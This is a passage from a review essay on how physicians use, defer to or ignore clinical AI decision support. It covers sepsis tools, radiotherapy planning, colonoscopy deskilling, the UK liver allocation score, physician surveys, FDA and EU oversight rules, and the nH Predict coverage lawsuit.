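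Physicians' use of the system nevertheless fell from 68% to 30% over the study, and the odds that a physician would open it fell by 28% with each extra hour on shift. At that rate, a physician who opens it for 60% of patients at the start of a shift would open it for about 29% after four hours and 10% after eight.

Yesil plausibly attributes this to fatigue, although the department may also have been busier later in the shift. Fatigue does not explain the decline over the four weeks, since a shift in the last week is no more tiring than one in the first. Physicians may have lost interest once the system was no longer new, or they may have learned when it was worth using. The odds that they opened it were about three times as high when they were consulting radiology.

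Tired physicians in this trial used the AI less, although research on automation bias might suggest they would rely on it more. This was probably because opening the AI took effort, whereas accepting advice that is already on the screen takes almost none. The same physician might therefore neglect a system that has to be opened and, on the same night, overtrust one that displays its advice automatically.

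It is unclear how much patients lost. Length of stay was 4.9 hours in both units, and a 9.4-minute reduction in consultation time was not statistically significant. A rating of "clinically appropriate" also doesn't show that the advice was better than what the physician would have done without it.

Physicians may also find no use for an accurate prediction. In MARS-ED, a randomised trial in Maastricht, internal medicine specialists in the emergency department saw a machine learning score after making a first assessment and a preliminary plan. The score predicted patients' outcomes well, with an AUC of 0.84. But ReachMD reports that it changed the treatment plan of only 1 of 644 patients, and that admissions and use of intensive care were similar with and without it.

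One reason may be that the physicians had already formed a plan, which the diagnostic experiments suggest makes people less open to advice. A more basic reason is that a physician told that her patient is at high risk has probably already noticed how ill he is, and still has to work out what to do differently.

### Choosing between two radiotherapy plans

Radiotherapy planning software produces a plan that specifies how much radiation reaches the tumour and the organs around it, and an oncologist can inspect both doses before treatment starts. McIntosh, Conroy and colleagues (2021), in *Clinical integration of machine learning for curative-intent radiation treatment of patients*, compared plans from a random forest with plans made by people at the Princess Margaret Cancer Centre in Toronto. Oncologists saw both plans for each prostate cancer patient without knowing which was which, judged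 whether each was acceptable and chose one.

The first 50 patients had already been treated, so the choice had no consequences. For the next 50, the hospital delivered the plan that the oncologist chose:

| | Past patients | Patients awaiting treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Machine's plan acceptable | 92% | 86% |
| Machine's plan chosen over the human one | 83% | 61% |

The drop in the second row was statistically significant, and Hospital Healthcare reports that the researchers could not fully explain it. Fischer (2021), in *Clinicians hesitant to use AI, even in cases where algorithms are validated*, presents it as reluctance to use AI. But the oncologists did not know which plan the AI had made, so this explanation works only if they recognised its style. Other explanations fit the study design better. The people who made the competing plans may have taken more care when a patient would receive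 the result, and the oncologists may have examined both plans more closely. The patients and the group of oncologists also differed between phases, with seven oncologists in the first and nine in the second (UroToday, *Clinical integration of machine learning for curative intent radiation treatment of patients*, 2022).

Whatever the cause, the result is a reason to be cautious about the vignette experiments, because physicians may accept recommendations in a written case that they would reject for a real patient.

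The blinded comparison gave these oncologists an unusual amount of effective control, because they had a complete alternative to the machine's plan. The machine reduced the median planning time from 118 hours to 47, but a hospital saves that labour only if it stops making a human plan as well. The oncologist could then accept the machine's plan or send it back, but would have no second plan to compare it with. In the second phase, 86% of the machine's plans were acceptable, and oncologists chose 61% over the human plan. For roughly a quarter of patients, the machine's plan was acceptable but the oncologist preferred the human one, and without a second plan those patients would have received the machine's.

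*Clinical implementation of an automated VMAT treatment planning script*, a report from July 2026, describes three years of automated planning for head and neck cancer at one institution, including 1,000 consecutive patients. The automated plans delivered less radiation to several healthy organs than manual plans did, while still giving the tumour enough. In an earlier validation phase, they lowered doses to the spinal cord and salivary glands, and physicians preferred them in most comparisons, which is a strong argument for the software. The report compares doses, so it doesn't establish how many patients had fewer side effects. But physicians can measure radiation doses before treatment, so they have better grounds for trusting these plans than for trusting a sepsis dose recommended by software.

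### An LLM that speaks up only when it finds a problem

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) describes an LLM tool that avoids some of the problems of the emergency department system. The tool, AI Consult, checks clinicians' work in the background at Penda Health, a group of clinics in Nairobi, and alerts them when it finds a possible mistake. The researchers compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, with and without the tool, and independent physicians reviewed a sample for errors. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

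This is among the better evidence that an LLM can improve treatment decisions in real clinics. However, some of the researchers work for OpenAI, whose model the tool uses. Physicians looked for errors in written records, so a clinician who writes more complete notes because the tool prompts her may appear to make fewer errors. The randomised trial in Kenyan clinics that Ranji cites is a reason to take this possibility seriously, because it found better documentation but no effect on treatment failure.

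The researchers also report that the results depended on actively encouraging clinicians to use the tool. Along with the emergency department trial, this suggests that the benefit of good advice depends heavily on how it is delivered to physicians. A tool that interrupts only when it disagrees saves physicians the effort of asking, but it also gives them a reason to be less vigilant when no alert appears, which is the other form of automation bias.

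### Colonoscopy with the software switched off

A physician who relies on an AI tool for long may become worse at finding mistakes on her own. The best-known evidence of this comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible growths on the video while the physician examines the bowel. She looks for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer, and usually removes them during the examination, so any she misses are left untreated.

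Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software at the end of 2021. Afterwards, the date of the examination determined whether the physician had AI. The researchers compared the three months before its introduction with the three months after:

| Examinations | Number | Share in which the physician found an adenoma |
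|---|---|---|
| Before, without AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The 19 physicians had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience cannot explain the drop.

A heavier workload might explain the drop in adenoma detection. The centres performed 795 of these examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, about 74% more. Physicians who examine more patients in the same number of weeks may have less time for each, and would then find fewer adenomas even if their skills had not changed.

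The third row of the table shows that physicians found adenomas less often with AI in the second period than without it in the first. This is another reason for doubt, because if they had merely come to depend on the software, they would probably have done about as well with it as they did before. Something else may have lowered detection in both groups, such as hurried examinations or patients who were less likely to have adenomas. Alternatively, the software may have helped too little to make up for a real loss of skill.

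The study is therefore a reason to look for deskilling, but weak evidence of how large it is. A better test would run for longer and also follow physicians at similar centres without AI, to see whether their detection fell over the same months. Three months is a short time to lose a skill acquired over 2,000 examinations, but long enough to get used to waiting for a marker on the screen, a habit that might disappear after a few weeks without the software.

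These studies did not measure whether a similar effect occurs when physicians choose doses, though the risk there could be greater. A physician who has stopped estimating doses has no estimate of her own to compare with an unusual recommendation. She may still find a missed adenoma at the next examination, but a poor dose may leave no sign that a better one was available.

### A formula that decides who is offered a liver

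Physicians could decline to use any of the systems described so far, but surgeons in the UK have much less choice about which patient is offered a donated liver. Livers used to go to regional centres, whose physicians chose among their own patients. In 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation, introduced the *National Liver Offering Scheme*. Under the scheme, most livers from donors who have died from loss of brain function are offered to a named adult anywhere in the country.

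The scheme ranks most patients by a Transplant Benefit Score. Allen, Taylor and colleagues, in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, describe the two statistical models behind it, one of survival on the waiting list and one of survival after a transplant. The score is the difference between their predictions over five years:

score = expected survival with this liver − expected survival without a transplant.

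The five-year limit matters a great deal for younger patients. Consider two hypothetical patients and how many years each can expect to live:

| | With a transplant | Without | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-year-old, next 5 years | 4.6 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| 62-year-old, next 5 years | 4.2 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 30-year-old, next 20 years | 16 | 5 | 11 |
| 62-year-old, next 20 years | 11 | 3 | 8 |

The older patient has more to gain over five years, because he is likely to die sooner without a transplant and nearly as likely to survive with one. The younger patient gains more over twenty years, but the score does not count survival beyond five years.

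PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025) quotes researchers who examined the formula and found that the benefit it predicts rises with age. Older patients who were not ill enough to qualify for the waiting list had a higher predicted benefit than many younger patients with severe and urgent disease. PSC Support and the other patient groups asked for a correction. Even if age makes waiting more dangerous, that doesn't justify ranking someone who doesn't yet need a transplant above someone who urgently does.

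The models use ordinary statistics, so a surgeon could work through the calculation for her patient. She could understand exactly why he ranked low and believe that the five-year limit was unfair to him. Understanding the formula would help her argue for changing it, but would not let her move him up the waiting list for a liver.

### What surgeons could still decide

Surgeons still have limited influence within the scheme. They decide whether to put a patient forward for the waiting list, although NHS Blood and Transplant (2025) requires all centres to use the same criteria and has a separate route for exceptional cases. They can also decline a liver they consider unsuitable for the named patient.

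Surgeons often use their right to decline a liver offered to a particular patient. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* covers March 2018 to September 2025. Half of the patients who received named offers had two or fewer, but 69 had 11 or more, and one had 34. The review counts offers but doesn't assess whether surgeons were right to decline them. A surgeon who declines a liver also can't give it to another of her patients, because the scheme offers it to the next person in line.

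Livers from donors who died after their heart stopped are exempt from the ranking. The scheme still offers these to a centre, which chooses the recipient. They made up about a quarter of transplants in the period (1,699 of 6,623), so surgeons could sometimes give a liver to a patient the formula ranked low.

During the first wave of COVID-19, from late March to early July 2020, NHS Blood and Transplant also let centres consider a liver for any of their waiting patients instead of only the one selected by the formula. The rule could therefore be relaxed quickly. Surgeons performed 140 planned adult transplants in that time. There were too few transplants, and conditions were too unusual, to show whether the surgeons' choices were better than the formula's.

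Patients overall have not clearly fared worse under the scheme. In the years before it, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, compared with 6% to 12% in the years since. Survival one year after a transplant did not change significantly. These are before-and-after comparisons, and the pandemic interrupted them. They are also averages, which could stay the same even if one age group gained at another's expense.

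### How the liver score has changed

Correcting the formula has taken several years and involved a committee. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a 2020 paper for its Liver Advisory Group, says that the score introduced in 2018 used models from 2014. It also records concern about the number of offers to patients with liver cancer. According to PSC Support, NHS Blood and Transplant later adjusted the score to address an unintended effect on these patients.

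Updating the models took longer than planned because the first attempt gave unexpected results. The cause appeared to be the models' baseline year of registration, and the group agreed in 2021 to use a more recent year. The new estimates took effect in October 2022. In May 2023, the organisation removed the effect of being in hospital from the models for patients without cancer. Admission is partly a physician's decision, so this had been one of the few items in the score that physicians could influence.

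In September 2019, an update to the kidney and pancreas schemes accidentally altered the liver scheme, affecting how many patients appeared as named candidates. The error took eight days to remove. A surgeon could hardly have detected it from the offers she received, because she never sees the ranking a correct calculation would have produced.

Some younger patients now have another route to a transplant. Royal Free Hospital's *Survival against odds* describes a programme that prioritises critically ill patients whose chronic liver disease has suddenly worsened, many of them in their thirties or forties. Physicians previously considered these patients too sick for a transplant, and 70% died within 28 days. The programme had only 96 registrations by September 2025, and it does not change how the score treats everyone else.

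A review of the whole scheme has also finished. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, reports that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford will lead the implementation of its recommendations. The version of the allocation policy in force from October 2025 changed only how many livers a centre may accept at once and the rules for splitting a liver between two patients.

### Ignoring advice, deferring to it and being bound by it

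A physician who ignores alerts keeps full control of the decision but gives up the influence over the outcome that a good warning would have given her. She loses little if most alerts are false. She can also easily regain that influence by reading the next alert, and a hospital can make this more likely by sending fewer alerts.

Deference is harder to detect because the physician signs every order, and neither she nor the hospital can tell from the signature whether she considered an alternative. If the system is better than she is, her patients benefit. But the longer she defers, the less able she may be to notice when it is wrong, so her right to refuse may eventually be of little use. Deciding some cases without the system, where she does about as well on her own, would help her keep that ability.

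A surgeon bound by the liver score may have the skill and a good reason to disagree with it, yet be unable to act. She loses more influence than physicians in the other two cases, but the loss is visible, which is how patient groups and researchers came to challenge the formula. The restriction also protects other patients, because a surgeon who moves her patient up the list takes a liver from someone else, whereas a physician who overrides a sepsis dose affects only her own patient. The surgeon should therefore have a say in the formula and a quick way to appeal in exceptional cases, but should not be able to override it at her own discretion.

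## Surveys and interviews on physicians' professional role

Hospital records can show that a physician ignored an alert, but not what would have persuaded her to act on it. When researchers ask physicians what they need, their answers often mix together the wish to know why a system recommends something, the wish for evidence that following it helps patients, and the wish to keep the final decision. A system can meet one of these wishes without meeting the others. For example, a dosing model may give no reasons for its recommendations even if it succeeded in a large trial, and a score that is easy to understand may never have been tested in a trial.

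### Reasons, evidence and the last word

Zhang, Qi and colleagues (2026) made physicians choose between these wishes in *Receptiveness of physicians towards artificial intelligence-driven drug prescription*, a survey on AI that prescribes drugs. Between May and September 2025, 3,493 physicians at 76 Chinese hospitals took part. The researchers kept 2,708 questionnaires after excluding incomplete, hurried and poor-quality ones.

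Physicians ranked five features of a clinical AI system from 1 (most important) to 5. Expediency, which mainly meant fitting into their work and saving time, averaged 1.9, proven efficacy 2.0, and explainability 3.5. About 17% strongly insisted that a system explain its prescriptions, while 47% said it must explain its reasoning when it disagrees with the physician. The HIV clinicians interviewed for *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* (2026) also mostly wanted explanations when a prediction differed from their view. Physicians who read explanations only when they disagree with the system save time, but they will not see its reasoning when they and the system make the same mistake.

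Explanations look more important in surveys that don't ask physicians to give anything up for them. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 57 intensive care and emergency clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, including 24 physicians, and all 57 rated transparency as important or very important. *Perspectives of Oncologists on the Ethical Implications of Using Artificial Intelligence* (Hantel, Walsh and colleagues, 2024) asked 204 US oncologists who must be able to explain a model before it helps choose treatments. Of the respondents, 84.8% said oncologists must be able to explain it, and just 7.8% would accept a model that only researchers could explain.

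Most physicians also want AI tools to be validated, but many may accept much less than a clinical trial. The AMA asked physicians in 2026 how important various attributes were in "facilitating the adoption of tools using AI into your practice". Of 1,490 respondents, 88% rated validation by a trusted entity, with monitoring over time, as important, compared with 48% for a recommendation from leaders in their field and 44% for use by other physicians they know. A smaller group of 422 could pick two kinds of evidence they look for. Half chose peer-reviewed literature, which can mean a test of accuracy on old records rather than a trial, and 40% chose US clinical trials. Physicians who insist on a trial have few tools to choose from. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* cites an analysis of 521 AI devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), of which only 22 had been validated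 in randomised trials.

Zhang and colleagues made physicians choose between their own autonomy in the final decision and a model's clinical efficacy, and 65.8% put autonomy first. Many probably doubted that a model would do better than they would, or saw their own control as a protection for patients, although taken literally, their answer means they would accept worse results for patients to stay in control. The result is good evidence that physicians want a veto, but it provides little evidence of how well they would use it.

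Physicians also disagree about where such systems should start. In the Chinese survey, 74% chose situations with standard guidelines and 44% chose decisions that depend on many variables. By contrast, five Emory clinicians who discussed a sepsis case saw little use for AI in choosing the first fluids and antibiotics, but were more open to it for later fluids, vasopressors and steroids. Five people are too small a group to settle the question, but both views make sense. Physicians can check a system's advice against a guideline when one exists. They most need help with complicated decisions, though they are also least able to check the advice there.

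### Three radiology departments

*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) examines what physicians do when an AI system gives no reasons for its results. Starting in January 2019, the researchers spent ten months in three departments of a large US teaching hospital, studying 40 radiologists and recording more than 1,000 diagnoses. The radiologists formed their own judgement before opening the AI's result. In all three departments, the result usually differed from their judgement, and they complained that they couldn't tell why.

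| | Lung cancer | Breast cancer | Bone age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | CT scan with many adjustable slices | Mammograms from a few angles | One X-ray of the hand |
| Uncertainty before seeing the AI's result | High | High | Lower |
| Usual response to a different result | Examined it closely and often changed their minds | Looked briefly and dismissed it | Looked at the same X-ray again and rarely changed their minds |

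Lebovitz and colleagues use the term "AI interrogation practices" for how lung radiologists checked the areas an AI had marked. The radiologists zoomed in on each area, scrolled through the neighbouring slices, changed the contrast and compared older scans. The AI marked three spots that one radiologist had not flagged, and he rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. The radiologists looked for reasons in the patient's scan and learned nothing about how the software worked.

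Breast radiologists read images from over 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on each. After years of seeing the AI mark harmless tissue, most of them had decided that its results weren't worth the time. They also weren't reassured when it marked nothing. One said that she could not call off a biopsy just because the tool classified an area as normal, which is the opposite of the automation bias that missing alerts can cause. Radiologists who assessed bone age had no way to check the precision of their software, because they compared each X-ray with textbook images one year apart, while the software gave ages such as 6 years and 4 months.

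Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that physicians examine unexplained AI results when the AI reduces their uncertainty, when they have time, and when they have rich evidence to examine. The study covered three departments, which is too few to separate the effects of these conditions. If rich evidence matters most, unexplained sepsis doses are hard to examine, because a physician can examine the patient again but no scan will show the right dose.

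The study describes both accepting and ignoring an AI's results without reflection as close to automation. This description fits accepting them, but a radiologist who ignores the results is doing the work herself, and she may be right to ignore them. The researchers had no long-term outcomes to compare, so they could show that lung radiologists became more confident after checking the AI's results, but not that they became more accurate.

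### What users of sepsis tools rely on

*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports interviews with 13 physicians and 7 nurses who had used TREWS, the Johns Hopkins sepsis warning system, for at least six months. Its screen starred the measurements that had contributed most to an alert, but clinicians had little time to explore such features. Some wrongly believed the model simply checked readings against fixed thresholds. They didn't think knowing its logic in a particular case would change what they did.

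Instead, clinicians relied on colleagues and department heads who recommended the system, on studies of its performance, and on their own experience of how it behaved with different patients. One emergency physician wanted to know whether the patients in the validation study resembled their own. Clinicians could also check an alert at the bedside, because the developers had agreed to delay it until the patient showed a sign of organ damage. The delay made the alerts easier to trust but reduced the early warning that makes such systems useful.

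Experience is the weakest of these grounds, because a patient's recovery after an alert doesn't show that the alert was needed. Some clinicians said they would act on alerts before symptoms appeared if they had seen patients develop sepsis after a dismissed alert. These cases are informative only if the physician also counts the dismissed alerts that weren't followed by sepsis.

*Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* reports that at another hospital, specialist nurses monitored a system called Sepsis Watch and passed its output to emergency physicians, along with their own assessment. A physician can question a nurse about the patient even when neither of them can get an explanation from the model. But the physician then depends on the nurse's judgement about which warnings deserve attention.

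Other clinicians value explanations more than the TREWS users did. All the cardiovascular professionals interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (2026) said that explanations made a decision support tool more valuable. But they too said that trust develops mainly through experience with a system.

### From deciding to reviewing

Most of the Chinese physicians preferred a system that prescribes subject to their approval over one that acts alone. Reviewing prescriptions instead of writing them would still change their job considerably. Zhang and colleagues had already tried this arrangement with an AI that decided on a preventive drug for transplant patients. They report that most physicians and patients accepted it and that compliance was high.

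The TREWS users did not feel they had lost authority. They said an alert might make them think of another diagnosis, but that this was different from being swayed by it. Their view deserves some caution, because physicians in the dosing experiments moved towards advice without fully adopting it, and people may not notice such a shift in their own thinking.

Physicians also want some control over how they receive advice. Of 11 Emory clinicians who compared mock alerts, 10 preferred a version they could opt into over one they had to opt out of. Eight preferred an alert that did not mention AI, partly because they were tired of the term, although all 11 stressed that explainability was important. A physician who doesn't know that a recommendation came from a model has no reason to ask what data the model was trained on. The mock alerts differed in several ways at once, so the evidence for these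 preferences is tentative.

A reviewing physician may have to explain a plan she did not make. Hantel and colleagues asked oncologists what they would do if an FDA-approved model chose a different drug regimen from theirs. The most common answer (36.8%) was to present both regimens and let the patient decide. Among oncologists who had said that patients need not be able to explain the model, 34.5% gave this answer. Hantel and colleagues find it paradoxical to expect patients to decide about recommendations they are not expected to understand. This is less paradoxical if the oncologist describes the survival and side effects of each regimen, which she can do without explaining the model.

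About 77% of the oncologists surveyed said they should protect patients from biased AI, but only 28% were confident that they could judge how representative a model's data were.

The evidence that physicians lose standing with colleagues is only indirect. In the AMA survey, 40% were concerned that their colleagues would lose skills because of AI, compared with 28% who were concerned about losing their own. One TREWS user criticised people who stop assessing patients and just follow a tool. Physicians who rely on AI may therefore seem careless to others. Those who reject it could also face consequences, since several TREWS users feared that regulators would use such systems to standardise care even where a clinician disagreed.

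### What patients want

Patients mostly want clinicians to make the decisions, with AI advising them. In a survey of cancer patients described in *Artificial intelligence in oncology*, 84% indicated that AI would be more acceptable if they were assured that healthcare professionals would remain involved, the most common choice among the options offered. About a third of those who described a concern asked, without prompting, that a human professional stay in control.

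This may matter less to patients when they are acutely ill. epocrates' *Patient trust in AI-supported care depends on context, clinician control* (2026) summarises workshops in which 34 adults in Queensland, Australia, discussed four hypothetical scenarios. They wanted the clinician to remain the key care provider, but when someone was acutely ill, they put rapid, potentially lifesaving care ahead of their concerns about data and the care relationship. Neither group had to choose between a physician's decision and a better result from AI alone, so their answers don't show what they would give up to keep the physician in charge.

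Patients expect the clinician who makes a decision to be accountable for it. Physicians are less sure, at least about legal responsibility. Only 47% of the oncologists surveyed thought physicians shared responsibility for medico-legal problems caused by AI, while 91% assigned responsibility to developers.

### The American Medical Association's position

The AMA prefers the term "augmented intelligence", and its chief executive, John Whyte, said in 2026 that AI must be designed to "enhance—not replace—physicians", according to Fierce Healthcare's *AMA*. *6 keys to improve AI for treatment choices*, an article by Robeznieks on the AMA's website, summarises the policy the AMA adopted in 2018, which calls for practising physicians to help design, validate and introduce AI, and for more education about its limits. The article's six requirements for decision support, including "No black boxes",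 come from an essay by two physician researchers, Edward Shortliffe and Martin Sepúlveda, not from the policy.

*To succeed with health care AI, get rid of the black box* (Robeznieks, 2024) reports that the AMA later added principles on oversight, disclosure, physician liability, privacy and insurers' use of automated decisions. In the same article, Alexander Ding, a radiologist and AMA trustee, argues that heat maps on medical images build trust and so increase use. This is a weak argument for explanations because physicians may also come to trust the kinds of heat map that failed the scrambling tests.

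The AMA makes a good case for involving physicians early, since they know which data a medical record omits. Its general position helps them less with a particular patient, because a system meant to enhance their judgement will sometimes contradict it. The AMA also represents physicians, so its view that AI should not replace them is weaker evidence than a trial comparing the results of AI and physicians.

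### How far to trust the answers

The surveys differ greatly in how they found their respondents. The smallest, *Oncologists' knowledge, attitudes and needs about artificial intelligence in clinical oncology*, covered Luxembourg in 2026:

| Survey | Respondents | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 2,708 physicians | 92% of those who took part finished |
| AMA | Up to 1,692 physicians, depending on the question | No rate given |
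| Darla and colleagues | 57 clinicians | Unknown, because flyers and word of mouth spread the invitation |
| Hantel and colleagues | 204 oncologists | 52.7% |
| Luxembourg survey | 25 oncologists | 59.5% |

Hantel and colleagues' surveys reached 387 oncologists, and 204 replied, which is a respectable response rate. Of those, 173 (85%) said that oncologists must be able to explain a treatment model. The 183 who didn't reply may have different views, because people with strong views about AI are probably more likely to answer a survey about it. If none of the 183 agreed, the share among all 387 would be 45%, and if all of them did, it would be 92%. Neither extreme is likely, but if 60% of them agreed, the share would be 73%.

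Some of the responses are also old. Hantel and colleagues finished collecting theirs in July 2023. *Physicians' Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, a German study from 2025, surveyed physicians between February 2021 and January 2022, before ChatGPT was released. The TREWS interviews date from 2018 and 2019. Some of the people who developed TREWS also co-authored the interview study.

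A more basic problem is that physicians may not behave as they say they will. Radiologists in all three departments were generally positive about AI and complained that it didn't give reasons, yet only those in one department regularly used the AI's results. A questionnaire would probably have predicted the same behaviour in all three. In the dosing experiments, too, physicians' ratings of explanations did not correspond to their behaviour. All 25 Luxembourg oncologists had used LLMs, five of them for clinical decision support, although few LLMs have the trial evidence that physicians say they want.

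To find out which of the three wishes matters in practice, a hospital would have to vary what it gives physicians. It could show some physicians a system's reasons and others its trial results, let both groups overrule the system, and compare how often each group rejects good and bad recommendations.

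## Laws, court cases and mock-jury studies on who decides and who is liable

US law treats a physician's ability to check a software recommendation as a safeguard. Software that gives physicians enough information to check its recommendations, and meets a few other conditions, does not legally count as a medical device, so the FDA does not oversee it as one.

### When decision-support software escapes device regulation

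Congress created this exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets it. The guidance is final but not legally binding, and the current version, which FDA (2026) issued on 29 January, replaced one from 6 January. To be exempt, software must meet four conditions:

- it does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and monitors;
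- it works with medical information, such as a diagnosis, a single blood result or a guideline;
- it gives a health professional recommendations without directing her decision;
- it is intended to let her review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on it.

For the last condition, FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language which data the software needs, how they built it, whom they tested it on and how well it performed. FDA also recommends that the software show what matters in the patient's case, including any missing data. Physicians can use most of this information to judge when a model is reliable, though FDA also expects them to see which variables mattered most.

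FDA does not consider software for urgent decisions to meet the fourth condition, because a physician is unlikely to have time for the review. Such software therefore remains a device even after the January revisions. According to the National Law Review, the 6 January version removed most of the statements that software for time-critical decisions automatically fails the third condition. The 29 January version deleted another.

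The guidance is more lenient about single recommendations. FDA normally considers a recommendation of one specific treatment to be a directive, but it does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. A developer would have difficulty arguing that only one dose of sepsis fluids is appropriate, because physicians disagree about the right balance.

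| System | Likely status | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Readable score for long-term heart risk | FDA does not enforce the device rules | Not urgent, and uses familiar data |
| The same score for the next 24 hours | Device | Urgent |
| Black-box dose for septic shock | Device | Urgent, and specifies a treatment |
| Black-box ranking of drugs for a chronic illness | Depends on what the developer discloses | Not urgent |
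| LLM summary of a guideline, with a link | Probably exempt | The physician can read the guideline |
| LLM answer based on a scan | Device | Analyses an image |

(FDA gives the two heart scores as examples. The other rows apply its conditions to systems of the kinds discussed earlier.)

Whether a physician can follow the model therefore does not by itself determine whether it is regulated. A simple sepsis alarm is a regulated device even if she can calculate it by hand, while a black-box model for a chronic illness might not be. Its developer would have to show which variables influenced the recommendation, probably with feature importance scores, but the guidance describes no test of whether such scores accurately reflect how the model works.

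LLMs raise the same problem because their written reasons can omit what determined the answer. The FDA also keeps software under its oversight if nobody can verify that the software's information comes from well-understood and accepted sources. That would be hard to verify for everything a general LLM learned in training, but much easier for an LLM that retrieves a named guideline.

The exemption makes sense for a program that matches a patient to a published guideline, since a physician can repeat the comparison herself, but it is harder to justify for a ranking she can't reproduce. Clinicians who saw a biased X-ray model's explanations had the information they needed to discount its predictions but still followed many of them. A developer can thus meet the fourth condition by making review possible, even if physicians rarely review the output or do it badly.

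### Transparency rules for tools in medical records

A separate federal rule, HTI-1, covers decision support in certified medical records software. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), developers had until the end of 2024 to provide details such as a tool's intended use, uses it is not meant for, and the data used to train and test it. Users must be able to see a plain-language description, often called a model card, on the screen or through a link.

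The model card requirement may soon be abolished by ONC, the federal office that certifies records software. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* proposes removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria and revising seven, and one of the revisions would end the requirement. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* shows that this change would apply as soon as a final rule took effect. In late August 2026, ONC still listed it as a proposal, so the requirement remained.

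According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, ONC's reasons are that model cards have no demonstrated clinical usefulness and that the White House wants less regulation of AI. The first reason has some support, since users of the TREWS sepsis system had little time for extra information on the screen. But a model card can help show whether a tool was tested on patients like a hospital's own. The California Attorney General (2026), in a letter about the proposal, compares the cards to nutrition labels. The comparison is apt because a hospital committee can use the cards when choosing software, even if clinicians don't read them while treating patients.

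### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act (2024) regulates oversight more directly. It classes AI as high-risk if it is a medical device that an outside body must assess before sale, which covers most software that informs treatment decisions. Article 14 requires developers to design such systems so that the people overseeing them can:

- understand what the system can and cannot do;
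- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it.

Hospitals that use a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Knowing about automation bias offers little protection, however, since even physicians trained in AI did much worse in the Pakistani trial when an LLM's advice contained errors. The Act also sets no minimum for how many errors overseers must catch. A hospital could measure how many its physicians catch by occasionally inserting wrong recommendations into simulated cases.

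The duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a law that took effect in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, including emergency patient triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Those products include medical devices, so the later date applies to most treatment recommendation systems.

### nH Predict and the end of nursing care

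When an insurer uses an AI system to decide what to pay for, the system can also limit treatment that a physician has already chosen. nH Predict projects how long patients will need care after leaving hospital. It belongs to naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group acquired in 2020. In November 2023, patients and the families of patients who had died sued both companies.

They allege that the companies used nH Predict in place of physicians to deny coverage. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* describes an earlier report by the news site STAT, which claimed that managers set staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the projected number of days. If the goal applied to each patient, staff would have had almost no room to depart from the model's projection, since 1% of a 20-day stay is less than five hours. If it applied to the average across patients, they could have extended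 some stays and shortened others.

The companies deny that the model makes coverage decisions. *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* quotes a spokesperson for Optum, a UnitedHealth business, who told Becker's that staff use the model as a guide to the help a patient may need. The spokesperson said coverage depends on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan.

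No court has decided who is right. Judge John Tunheim dismissed several state-law claims because federal law overrides them, but let two contract claims proceed. UnitedHealth's plan documents stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, so the case concerns whether the company kept that promise. The accuracy of the model's projections would not by itself decide the outcome.

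The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires the companies to hand over documents on how nH Predict works and whether they designed it to replace physicians' decisions. They must also disclose how they evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who made care recommendations. The companies can keep the model's data, rules and source code private. These limits fit the contract claims, because a staff target could be better evidence than the code of who actually made the decisions.

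The order also cites a US Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that the model caused the denials, because the company may have changed other policies at the same time.

The companies later got an extra month, until 29 April 2026, to produce the documents, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the patients until 14 September to submit expert evidence for treating the case as a class action. In August, the two sides were disputing whether UnitedHealth could add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops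 customers from challenging prices that a regulator has accepted. The patients want compensation for having overpaid for their insurance, and the *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) argues that the company raised the defence too late.

### State laws that reserve decisions to physicians

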